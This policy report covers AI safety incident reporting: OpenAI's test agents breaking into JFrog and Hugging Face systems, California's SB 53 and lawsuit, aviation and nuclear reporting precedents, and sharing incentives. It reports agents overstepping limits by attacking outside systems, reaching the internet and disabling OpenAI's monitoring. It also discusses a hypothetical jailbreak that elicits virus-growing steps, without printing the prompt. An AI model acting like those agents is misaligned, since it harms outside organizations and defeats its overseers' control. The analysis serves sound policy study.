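A finding is much easier to share when it fits an established procedure, as OpenAI's notice to JFrog shows. OpenAI investigated an outage on 5 July, found that its agents had taken over JFrog's software, and told JFrog on 6 July. Security teams have reported software flaws this way for decades, and JFrog could write a patch. The notice did not prevent the intrusion, because the agents found another flaw in the same software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

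The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes an exchange among major model and cloud providers to detect and disrupt AI agents that attack computer systems, along with a common format for alerts. With such an exchange, Hugging Face could have circulated the attackers' server names and stolen credentials as soon as it extracted them. OpenAI could then have recognized its own server, provided that Hugging Face belonged to the exchange and OpenAI searched its records promptly. Neither company would have needed to know in advance that the attack came from an AI developer's own test.

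Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the attack confidentially. It first sent its logs to commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in-house. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted cybersecurity users, but a company needs that kind of access before it is attacked.

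### OpenAI's proposal to change SB 53

On 21 August, a month after its announcement, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law.

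SB 53 already covers incidents involving unreleased models, and the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable mainly because it did too little damage. Extending the law to earlier stages would therefore not have made it reportable by itself. Adding the new kind of incident would matter more, if California required developers to report it as well as monitor for it.

One clear strength of OpenAI's wording is that "could" would cover near misses, such as an agent that tries an expired password. But the definition depends on confidential information, so it might exclude an agent that shut down a hospital's servers without reading anything. It might also exclude the takeover of the German wiki and agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI.

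State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says California should have enacted the earlier, stricter SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Its reporting duty included models that acted without a user's request, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could also have disputed that the intrusion did so. The bill's annual outside audits might have helped more, because an auditor could have asked why the tests continued after the June alert. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

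OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so its later request for more regulation aroused suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports an expert's view that the request may help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller developer might struggle to pay for similar ones.

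The concern about mandatory monitoring and security is fair, and legislators could reduce it by applying the most expensive duties only to large developers, as SB 53 already does. It is a poor reason to reject broader incident reporting, because a short report costs very little. OpenAI may well have wanted both safer testing and a commercial advantage, but legislators can judge each proposed rule without deciding which motive was stronger.

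### The lawsuit and the price of disclosure

Political pressure on OpenAI began almost immediately. In July, US Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to The National (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the prototype was for internal use only. Members of Congress also requested key records but received little in response.

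By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the intrusion. Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. In 2025, he had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring under an agreement that included security commitments.

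On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the suit mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its promises about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta says that developing models this way makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), he calls the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents".

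OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

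The case shows why a company's lawyers might advise against disclosing safety problems. In his complaint, Bonta uses two OpenAI publications, its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report from a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

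This deterrent is weaker when outsiders already know about the incident. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the July intrusion quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced it, called the police and found the name of an OpenAI server. A company in that position gains from speaking first, whether or not a lawsuit follows. But without the October disclosure, outsiders might never have learned that agents had disabled OpenAI's monitoring. Lawyers at another developer could read the complaint and decide to keep a similar finding private.

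On the other hand, if disclosure brought immunity, a company could test dangerous models carelessly, harm someone else and then escape the consequences by publishing a report. Bonta's main allegations concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it promised, and publishing a blog post afterwards doesn't change either. A lawsuit can also cover questions that voluntary disclosure leaves out. METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their review covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question. A court can order the company to produce the records that would answer it.

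The state could protect candid reporting and still bring such cases. It could agree not to use a confidential incident report as evidence but still prove the same facts from other records, much as the 2015 sharing act does for cyber threat indicators. It could also seek lighter penalties for companies that report promptly. Broader mandatory reporting would help too, because a company that stayed silent would be breaking the law and would no longer simply be better off than one that reported.

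There is little sign so far that legal pressure has stopped OpenAI from publishing its findings. It published its October and November findings after Bonta had opened the investigation. But they were quoted in the lawsuit only later, less than three weeks ago. Any effect would also be hard to observe, because outsiders are least likely to discover the incidents that companies decide not to disclose.

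## What confidential reporting in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity has achieved

US aviation and nuclear power each set up a confidential reporting system after a disaster that followed a similar near miss. The people who learned from each near miss had no reliable way to warn everyone else. Both systems have run for more than 45 years, and US cybersecurity has had similar channels since the late 1990s. There is good evidence that the aviation system exposes hazards, but it is much harder to tell how many accidents or attacks any of these channels prevented.

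### Aviation reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia in poor visibility. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

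The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power over pilots or airlines.

A pilot who misreads a chart and descends 500 feet too low without an accident can report the mistake to NASA. An analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot and keeps the details of the event. If the chart is confusing, NASA can alert the organization responsible for it. NASA also puts the most useful reports in a public database and publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

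The pilot gets two protections. First, the FAA can't use the report in disciplinary action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it may still record a violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The 2015 sharing act has no equivalent of the second protection.

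ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026.

Distraction in the cockpit was one hazard that the reports helped expose. Investigators had already linked a 1974 crash to idle conversation during the approach, and ASRS reports showed that crews who landed safely had been distracted too. In 1981 the FAA introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential tasks and conversation during takeoff, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the rule.

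The reports are much less useful for measuring how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports, and mechanics sent 3%. Mechanics may know less about ASRS or have less need of its protection, so their low share doesn't show that they make few mistakes. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have read about it in the newsletter.

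A single credible report can therefore reveal a hazard, but even many reports can't show whether a fix made it rarer. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, similarly finds that data from a separate aviation reporting program are good for directing attention to risks but not for measuring how much those risks have changed. NASA itself calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

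### Nuclear operators that review each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, but their reactor was running at low power and they noticed the valve after about 20 minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned about this mistake.

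In 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and spread such lessons. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities visits each plant. The team watches control-room crews and maintenance work, interviews staff, writes a report and grades the plant.

INPO gives its findings to the utility's managers and does not publish them. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read the reviews. A public-interest group sought the NRC's copies of INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. The court protected commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally release to the public.

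The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a plant or close it, so it relies on other pressures, which the political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, every operator understood that another serious accident at any plant could end public support for all of them. INPO shared the grades it gave plants at private meetings of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the other executives. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account when it set premiums.

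These pressures sometimes failed. INPO repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but this had little effect until the NRC shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then bluntly told the utility's leaders how badly they had managed the plant, and the utility's top executives left in 1988.

### Better performance after 1979

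Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical US reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactor output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. No US power reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island.

INPO's contribution to this improvement is difficult to separate from the effects of other changes. After the accident, the NRC also tightened its rules on operator training and control-room design and expanded its program of resident inspectors at the plants. Operators gained experience, and some poorly performing plants closed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation of electricity markets and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance.

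Researchers can't compare INPO members with non-members, because all the US nuclear utilities joined. They also can't check whether plants with poor grades improved faster, because the grades are confidential. Shutdowns and output mostly measure reliability, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. In 2002, after more than two decades of INPO reviews, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

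INPO probably helped, since it gave managers detailed criticism from people who ran similar plants and strong reasons to act on it. But it always worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, so its record is poor evidence that confidential peer review would work without one.

### Automated sharing of cyber threats

The 2015 sharing act required the government to create a process for receiving threat information from companies. In 2016 the government opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service, now run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that passes cyber threat indicators directly between participants' computers. The US Government Accountability Office's *Implementation of CISA 2015* credits the act with enabling such tools and finds that organizations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information.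 That finding understates the role of ISACs, which had been operating for more than 15 years when the act passed.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has audited AIS several times. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
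|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal collection. Most of the fall in 2022 happened because one federal partner, which had shared about nine million indicators, stopped sharing. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that this partner had security concerns.

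AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $9,500 per participant at the 2024 level. The inspector general asked 135 participants how effective it was, and only ten replied, all private organizations. Those interviewed found the service useful, but participants who respond to an auditor are probably among the most engaged.

The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, because even a million addresses that attackers have abandoned are worth less than one they still use. In an earlier audit covering 2019 and 2020, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that participation had grown but that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information. The DOE Office of Inspector General, which audits the Department of Energy, has since described "information-sharing fatigue" from the quantity of indicators, though it did not identify a resulting drop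 in sharing.

AIS lost almost two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the 2015 sharing act was fully in force. Immunity from lawsuits was therefore not enough to keep organizations in the exchange, even though joining was free. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by CISA. AI developers who ask for similar legal protection may need it, but Congress shouldn't expect it to produce useful sharing by itself.

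There is even less public evidence on ISACs. Most are private bodies that publish little about how members use their alerts, and there appears to be no public study comparing members' losses with those of similar companies that didn't join. Such a study would have to adjust for security spending, because companies that join an ISAC probably already spend more.

### Four years of argument over a reportable incident

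Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 to supplement voluntary sharing. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to define by rule which companies and incidents the law covers, and the duty to report can't begin until that rule takes effect.

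In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would have required more than 300,000 organizations to report cyber incidents, including those that disrupt a company's ability to do business. If malicious software disabled a water utility's billing computers for an afternoon but never reached the pumps, the utility could not easily tell whether it had to report the incident. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, companies' main objections were that the definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, that the rule covered too many organizations and overlapped with other requirements, and that it would collect sensitive information from victims.

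CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule on reporting cyber incidents. It then aimed for May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025), and later for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). A funding lapse delayed a further round of public meetings until June. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA had not published it by early December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

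*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, treats this delay as a warning about defining the term "critical safety incident". The warning is apt because CISA had an easier task. Security teams have described intrusions in similar terms for years, and CISA's updated reporting form uses a standard catalog of attackers' methods. If four years wasn't enough to agree on when an intrusion is serious enough to report, a federal agency could take at least as long to define loss of control of an AI model.

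California avoided this delay by putting the definition in SB 53 itself, and the reporting duty began within months, but the definition is narrow and fixed. Congress could combine the two approaches by listing a few clear events in the statute, such as any theft of model weights, so that the duty applies to them at once. An agency could add harder cases later.

### Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries

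In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified the systems by seven features drawn from a review of the research literature, including purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is mandatory and what happens after a report.

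Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people report less when they expect to be fined. Agencies without regulatory power usually run the systems meant for learning, and regulators usually run the mandatory ones. An industry that wants both learning and accountability may need two channels, as aviation has. Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm.

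The strongest measured effect in the review comes from mandatory reporting. A 2023 study by Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The likely reason is that companies improved their security to avoid having to report. This supports clear legal duties but provides little evidence for confidentiality, because several states publish the notices they receive.

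Copying ASRS has proved difficult. NASA runs a similar system for US railroads with the Federal Railroad Administration, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part in 2022. Some withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. A neutral operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most railroads to join.

Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting. Their study can therefore show what those systems have in common, but not which features made them succeed, since systems with the same features may have failed elsewhere. They did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its drawbacks. They focused on harm that AI systems cause, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, so their advice is less relevant to attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model.

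### How far AI resembles these industries

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others, but a frontier AI company would be much easier to identify because there are only about five, by Khan's count. ASRS takes reports from individuals, though, and AI developers employ thousands of people. A neutral body could accept reports from engineers and combine several before publishing a lesson. It would need to offer engineers something different from what NASA offers pilots, because AI engineers have no license to lose. They mostly need protection from their employers, including from confidentiality agreements.

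INPO is a closer model for companies because it never depended on anonymity among its members. However, most nuclear utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Pennsylvania about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for customers, so their warnings can give away commercial secrets. INPO survived when some nuclear operators became competitors after states opened their electricity markets. But electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, so a safety report reveals much less about a utility's product than about an AI developer's.

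AI developers also have weaker reasons to police each other than nuclear operators do. The government's order in June 2026 took only Anthropic's models offline, and California sued only OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers may even gain customers from a competitor's incident. A catastrophe could turn the public against the whole industry, as nuclear operators feared, but AI developers have no mutual insurer that charges them more for poor safety in the meantime. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could put some of this pressure on its members if it inspected them and could penalize them.

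Pilots and nuclear operators also know what to report, such as a wrong altitude or an unplanned shutdown, and analysts can group similar cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyze AI incident data or compare it over time. A standard form would help. The one in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's version, its level of autonomy, the outside tools it could use and the suspected contributing factors. These details would help another developer recreate the event.

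Some AI findings are too dangerous to share the way ASRS shares its lessons, through a newsletter that gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. A pilot who reads about a confusing chart becomes safer, and publishing that information doesn't help anyone cause harm. A developer could publish a report about an agent with too many permissions in the same way. But if a model has guided someone through growing a pathogen, the transcript remains dangerous even after an analyst has removed every name.

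INPO's closed reviews would suit that material better. The Frontier Model Forum already limits who sees such findings, but its published agreement does not provide for members to inspect each other's safeguards. Visits by competitors' engineers would expose trade secrets, so independent reviewers would be more realistic. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face intrusion came close to this, but it did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is one of the main things an INPO team would have judged.

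## How the channels differ, and what secrecy gains and costs

An AI developer with a dangerous finding can voluntarily share it with the Frontier Model Forum's exchange or a federal agency. These channels accept many kinds of finding. The developer may also have to report it to California or the European Union, which can penalize developers that fail to report, but they mostly require reports only after someone has been harmed.

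| | Forum agreement | Federal groups | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six large developers | Federal agencies, and the AI developers and infrastructure companies that take part | Frontier developers, Cal OES and the officials to whom it may forward reports | Providers of models with systemic risk, the AI Office and national authorities |
| Trigger | A vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern | Mainly software flaws and cyberattacks; the task force has not defined its incidents | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | A serious incident; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
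| Duty to report | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | None | None published | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Legal protection | The agreement itself, plus the 2015 sharing act for cyber threat indicators | The 2015 sharing act for cyber threat indicators, until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | Exemption from the state's public-records law | Confidentiality rules, but the EU's public access law still applies |
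| Permitted use | Nine safety and security uses | Limits on regulators' use of indicators; no published limits for other findings | No bar on enforcement | Supervision and enforcement |
| What the public learns | General progress updates | Advisories and patches | An anonymized annual summary from 2027 | No regular publication; the Commission sometimes confirms a report |

Companies have the least protection in the channels they are required to use. When a Forum member shares a finding, its competitors are allowed to use it only for safety and security. A developer that reports to California or the AI Office gives evidence to a government that can penalize it.

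### Who falls between the channels

None of these channels requires a company to report an incident that was only a near miss. SB 53 and the EU AI Act also miss most warning signs in unreleased models. SB 53 covers such models but usually applies only once someone has been hurt. The EU AI Act excludes research before release, although the Code of Practice does not.

Developers outside the Forum depend on a member choosing to warn them. In a review covering the period to about October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data or model failures with other companies. The federal clearinghouse Gold Eagle includes makers of open models, but officials have not named them. Claims Journal lists Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection as US companies that offer such models, and of these only Meta belongs to the Forum.

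Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also harder to repair. The developer can't change copies that other people already hold, and often doesn't know who holds them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking the use of these models through the companies that host them, which can count downloads or queries. Warning those hosts would also be useful. Some large cloud companies belong to the Forum, but Hugging Face does not.

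Independent researchers can send reports to Cal OES or the CERT Coordination Center but have no right to learn what others have reported. Some also risk losing their accounts, because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor.

Foreign governments have few ways to get reports from these channels. California may forward a report to the US government but has no express authority to send it to another country, while the AI Office can share reports with foreign regulators that agree to protect them. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models and notify the authorities. The Future of Life Institute points out that these rules don't specifically address catastrophic risks, but the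 Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about dangers in fields such as biology. None of the four channels has a published route to or from the Chinese authorities.

### One dangerous prompt in every channel

Suppose that in January 2027 a safety team at a Forum member finds a prompt that gets five models to explain, step by step, how to grow a dangerous virus. The models come from the team's own company, another Forum member, an American developer outside the Forum, a small French company, and a Chinese company that has released its model's weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the prompt.

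The team may send the prompt to the other five Forum members, because it is both a vulnerability and evidence of a capability of concern. Those members can use it to test their models and build filters, but the nine permitted uses don't clearly allow them to warn the three outside companies. The team's own company can warn them, although its lawyers would first have to consider antitrust law and, for the French and Chinese companies, export controls.

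The company may also tell the US government. CISA could accept the report, but the 2015 sharing act would probably not protect the report. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software. The federal task force wants early warnings of jailbreaks, but it has not published any rules on how its members may use these warnings.

California would not require a report, because nobody has suffered harm and no model has deceived its developer. The AI Office could not expect one either, because a dangerous answer alone is not a serious incident. If someone used the instructions and a person died, a company that had signed the Code would have to report within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

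The company could therefore lawfully tell many people about the prompt, but none of these rules would require it to tell anyone. Some of those who could reduce the danger would probably not hear about the prompt. For example, a university that runs the Chinese model on its own servers could put a filter in front of the model, and companies that make synthetic DNA could watch for orders that match the model's instructions.

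More companies might learn of the prompt if an outside biologist had found it. The CERT Coordination Center could warn all five developers and later publish a notice without the prompt, as it did for Inception. But if the biologist had first accepted a reward from one company, a non-disclosure agreement might prevent the biologist from warning the others.

### Why companies may share too little

Companies can have reasons to stay silent even when the law is clear and everyone would gain from sharing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. Each tries to minimize the total of its security spending and its expected loss from a breach. In the simplest version, a company's protection depends on its own spending plus the portion of the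 other's spending whose results the other shares.

Suppose developers A and B would each spend $10 million a year on finding and blocking jailbreaks if they worked alone. If each shares half of what it learns, every $1 million that A spends gives B the same protection as $500,000 of B's own spending, and vice versa. Each company can then be as well protected as before by spending about $6.67 million, a third less, because its own spending plus half of the other's adds up to $10 million.

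If A stops sharing but B continues, B gets no help and has to spend the full $10 million. A receives half the results of that larger effort, so it needs to spend only $5 million.

| Annual spending | B shares half | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares half | A $6.67 million, B $6.67 million | A $10 million, B $5 million |
| A withholds | A $5 million, B $10 million | A $10 million, B $10 million |

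If B shares, A saves $1.67 million by withholding. If B withholds, A spends $10 million either way, so even a small cost of sharing, such as a legal review, makes withholding the better choice. B faces the same incentives. Each company ends up spending $10 million, although both would prefer to cooperate.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies will share nothing unless someone adds an incentive. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) reaches the same result for a larger group that exchanges information only once, when disclosure is costly and nobody audits it. A 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite fits this prediction. About 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. But the survey doesn't show whether free-riding was the reason.

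The model assumes that a company gains nothing when a competitor suffers a breach, but an AI developer may win customers from that competitor, which gives it another reason to withhold information. The model also leaves out a deterrent to withholding, which is that the Forum's members deal with each other year after year and can stop sharing with a company they catch doing it.

Sharing doesn't always improve security, either. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units when its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose, but the public might not, especially if the main victims are outside the company, as they would be in a biological attack.

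**A duty to share.** If the law made A and B share half of what they learned, both would spend $6.67 million, provided an authority could check what each company knew. But a duty would not make them search harder. Each company ignores what its discoveries are worth to the other when it sets its research budget, so both spend less than would be best for the two together. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

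Under a reciprocity rule, A receives B's findings only if it shares its own. A then spends $6.67 million if it shares and $10 million if it doesn't, so it shares. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) describes reciprocity and regulation as two remedies for free-riding. But reciprocity is hard to enforce, because A could contribute old jailbreaks and keep the important one to itself.

**A liability shield.** Suppose sharing also exposes each company to lawsuits with an expected cost of $4 million. Cooperation would then cost each company $10.67 million, more than working alone, so even a reciprocity rule would fail. A shield that cut the legal cost to $1 million would reduce the total to $7.67 million and make cooperation worthwhile again. But A could still cut its costs to $5 million by withholding while B shared, so the shield would have to be paired with a duty or a reciprocity rule.

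Gordon and colleagues propose a different incentive. The sharing organization would pay each company a fixed subsidy and charge it for its partner's actual losses, so that each company would care about both companies' security. The organization would have to verify each company's losses and know how much security each dollar buys. This might work for credit card fraud, but nobody could reliably calculate how much withholding one jailbreak had contributed to a biological attack.

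### The argument for confidentiality

Supporters of confidential channels argue that publication helps attackers, that fear of exposure stops companies from reporting, and that a small group can fix a flaw.

Publication clearly helps attackers if the prompt still works, but how much depends on what the company publishes. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general information about a risk without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk. They would give details of a specific vulnerability first to those who can fix it. They also expect "security through obscurity" to fail for AI, as it has for computer security generally. If the company in the example announced that several models had a biological weakness until March, some attackers might start looking for similar prompts, but they would learn little about how to find one.

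The virus instructions need longer protection than the prompt does, because they still work after every affected model has a fix.

Fear of exposure is also an obstacle to reporting, as other industries have found. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and say safe harbors can help.

But companies don't fear all publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly published reports about people who misused their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such reports make a company look competent because they show it catching criminals. A report that its own safeguards failed is much more awkward, and may lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Hiding that report from the public doesn't protect the company if the agency that reads it can use it as evidence. This part of the argument therefore supports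 limiting how officials use reports more than keeping reports secret from the public.

The third claim is often wrong. A small group can repair a flaw only if it includes everyone who has to act, and the Frontier Model Forum's members make just two of the five models in the example. Adding a government agency to the group wouldn't fix the other three. The Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't automatically create the capacity to respond to them.

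Sometimes information should be shared beyond AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an image model that readily produces sexual images of children. The suppliers of its training data should check whether their collections contain real abuse images, and companies that build on the model should test their own products.

These claims justify sharing a working attack only with people who can do something about it, and keeping dangerous biological instructions secret for much longer. They don't justify hiding for years that a flaw existed or which company took four months to fix it.

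### The argument against secrecy

Critics object first that nobody outside the channel can check it. If the Forum's members say that sharing has made their models safer, outsiders can't tell a company that fixed the virus prompt in a day from one that never tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential. An independent expert with access to the records could check the companies' claims without publishing the prompt.

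Secrecy also favors established companies. In the example, the two Forum members can repair their models quietly while the French company keeps selling one with the same weakness. If a journalist later tests all five, the French company looks careless, though nobody warned it. Letting members use shared information only for safety and security doesn't solve this, because a safer product is a commercial advantage. A reciprocity rule could make matters worse for a small developer that can't afford a large safety team and has few discoveries to offer. The exchange could let it contribute in other ways, such as testing the prompts it receives and reporting the results.

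Secrecy also keeps information from users. This matters little to most people who chat with a model, because they can't do anything useful with a jailbreak prompt. It matters much more to a hospital that is choosing between two models or already runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The hospital needs to know that the safeguards failed, and if it runs its own copy, it may be the only party that can add a filter.

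Finally, a channel can leak. Someone who stole the jailbreaks Forum members have exchanged could attack several companies at once. Kolt and colleagues add that the intended recipients might misuse what they receive. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% in an exchange with six members and 91% in one with 120.

This is a good argument for storing less of the material but a poor one for publishing all of it, since publication gives it to everyone at once. The exchange could send each prompt only to the companies whose models it affects and delete the central copy once they finish testing. Checking old weaknesses against new models would then be harder, so each company would have to keep the relevant tests itself.

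The most serious objections to the current channels are that they lack an outside check and give large companies an advantage. Both problems come from who is allowed in, so the channels could address them by changing who they admit, without making the dangerous material public.

### Designs between secrecy and publication

**Delayed publication** gives companies time to repair a flaw and a reason to repair it before the publication date. The team in the example could tell all five developers in January that it would publish a notice in April. The notice would list the affected models and which ones had a fix, but leave out the prompt and the virus instructions.

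This works well if a repair removes the danger. It works less well for the Chinese model, because people can keep running old copies after April. Publishing the prompt might never be safe in that case, but a notice would at least tell universities and hospitals that their copies need a filter.

**Anonymized summaries** let companies learn from each other's mistakes without naming anyone. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) surveys 12 studies of cyber threat sharing, and some of the models include a trusted third party that pools, anonymizes and analyzes companies' reports. Companies would then not have to reveal their weaknesses directly to competitors.

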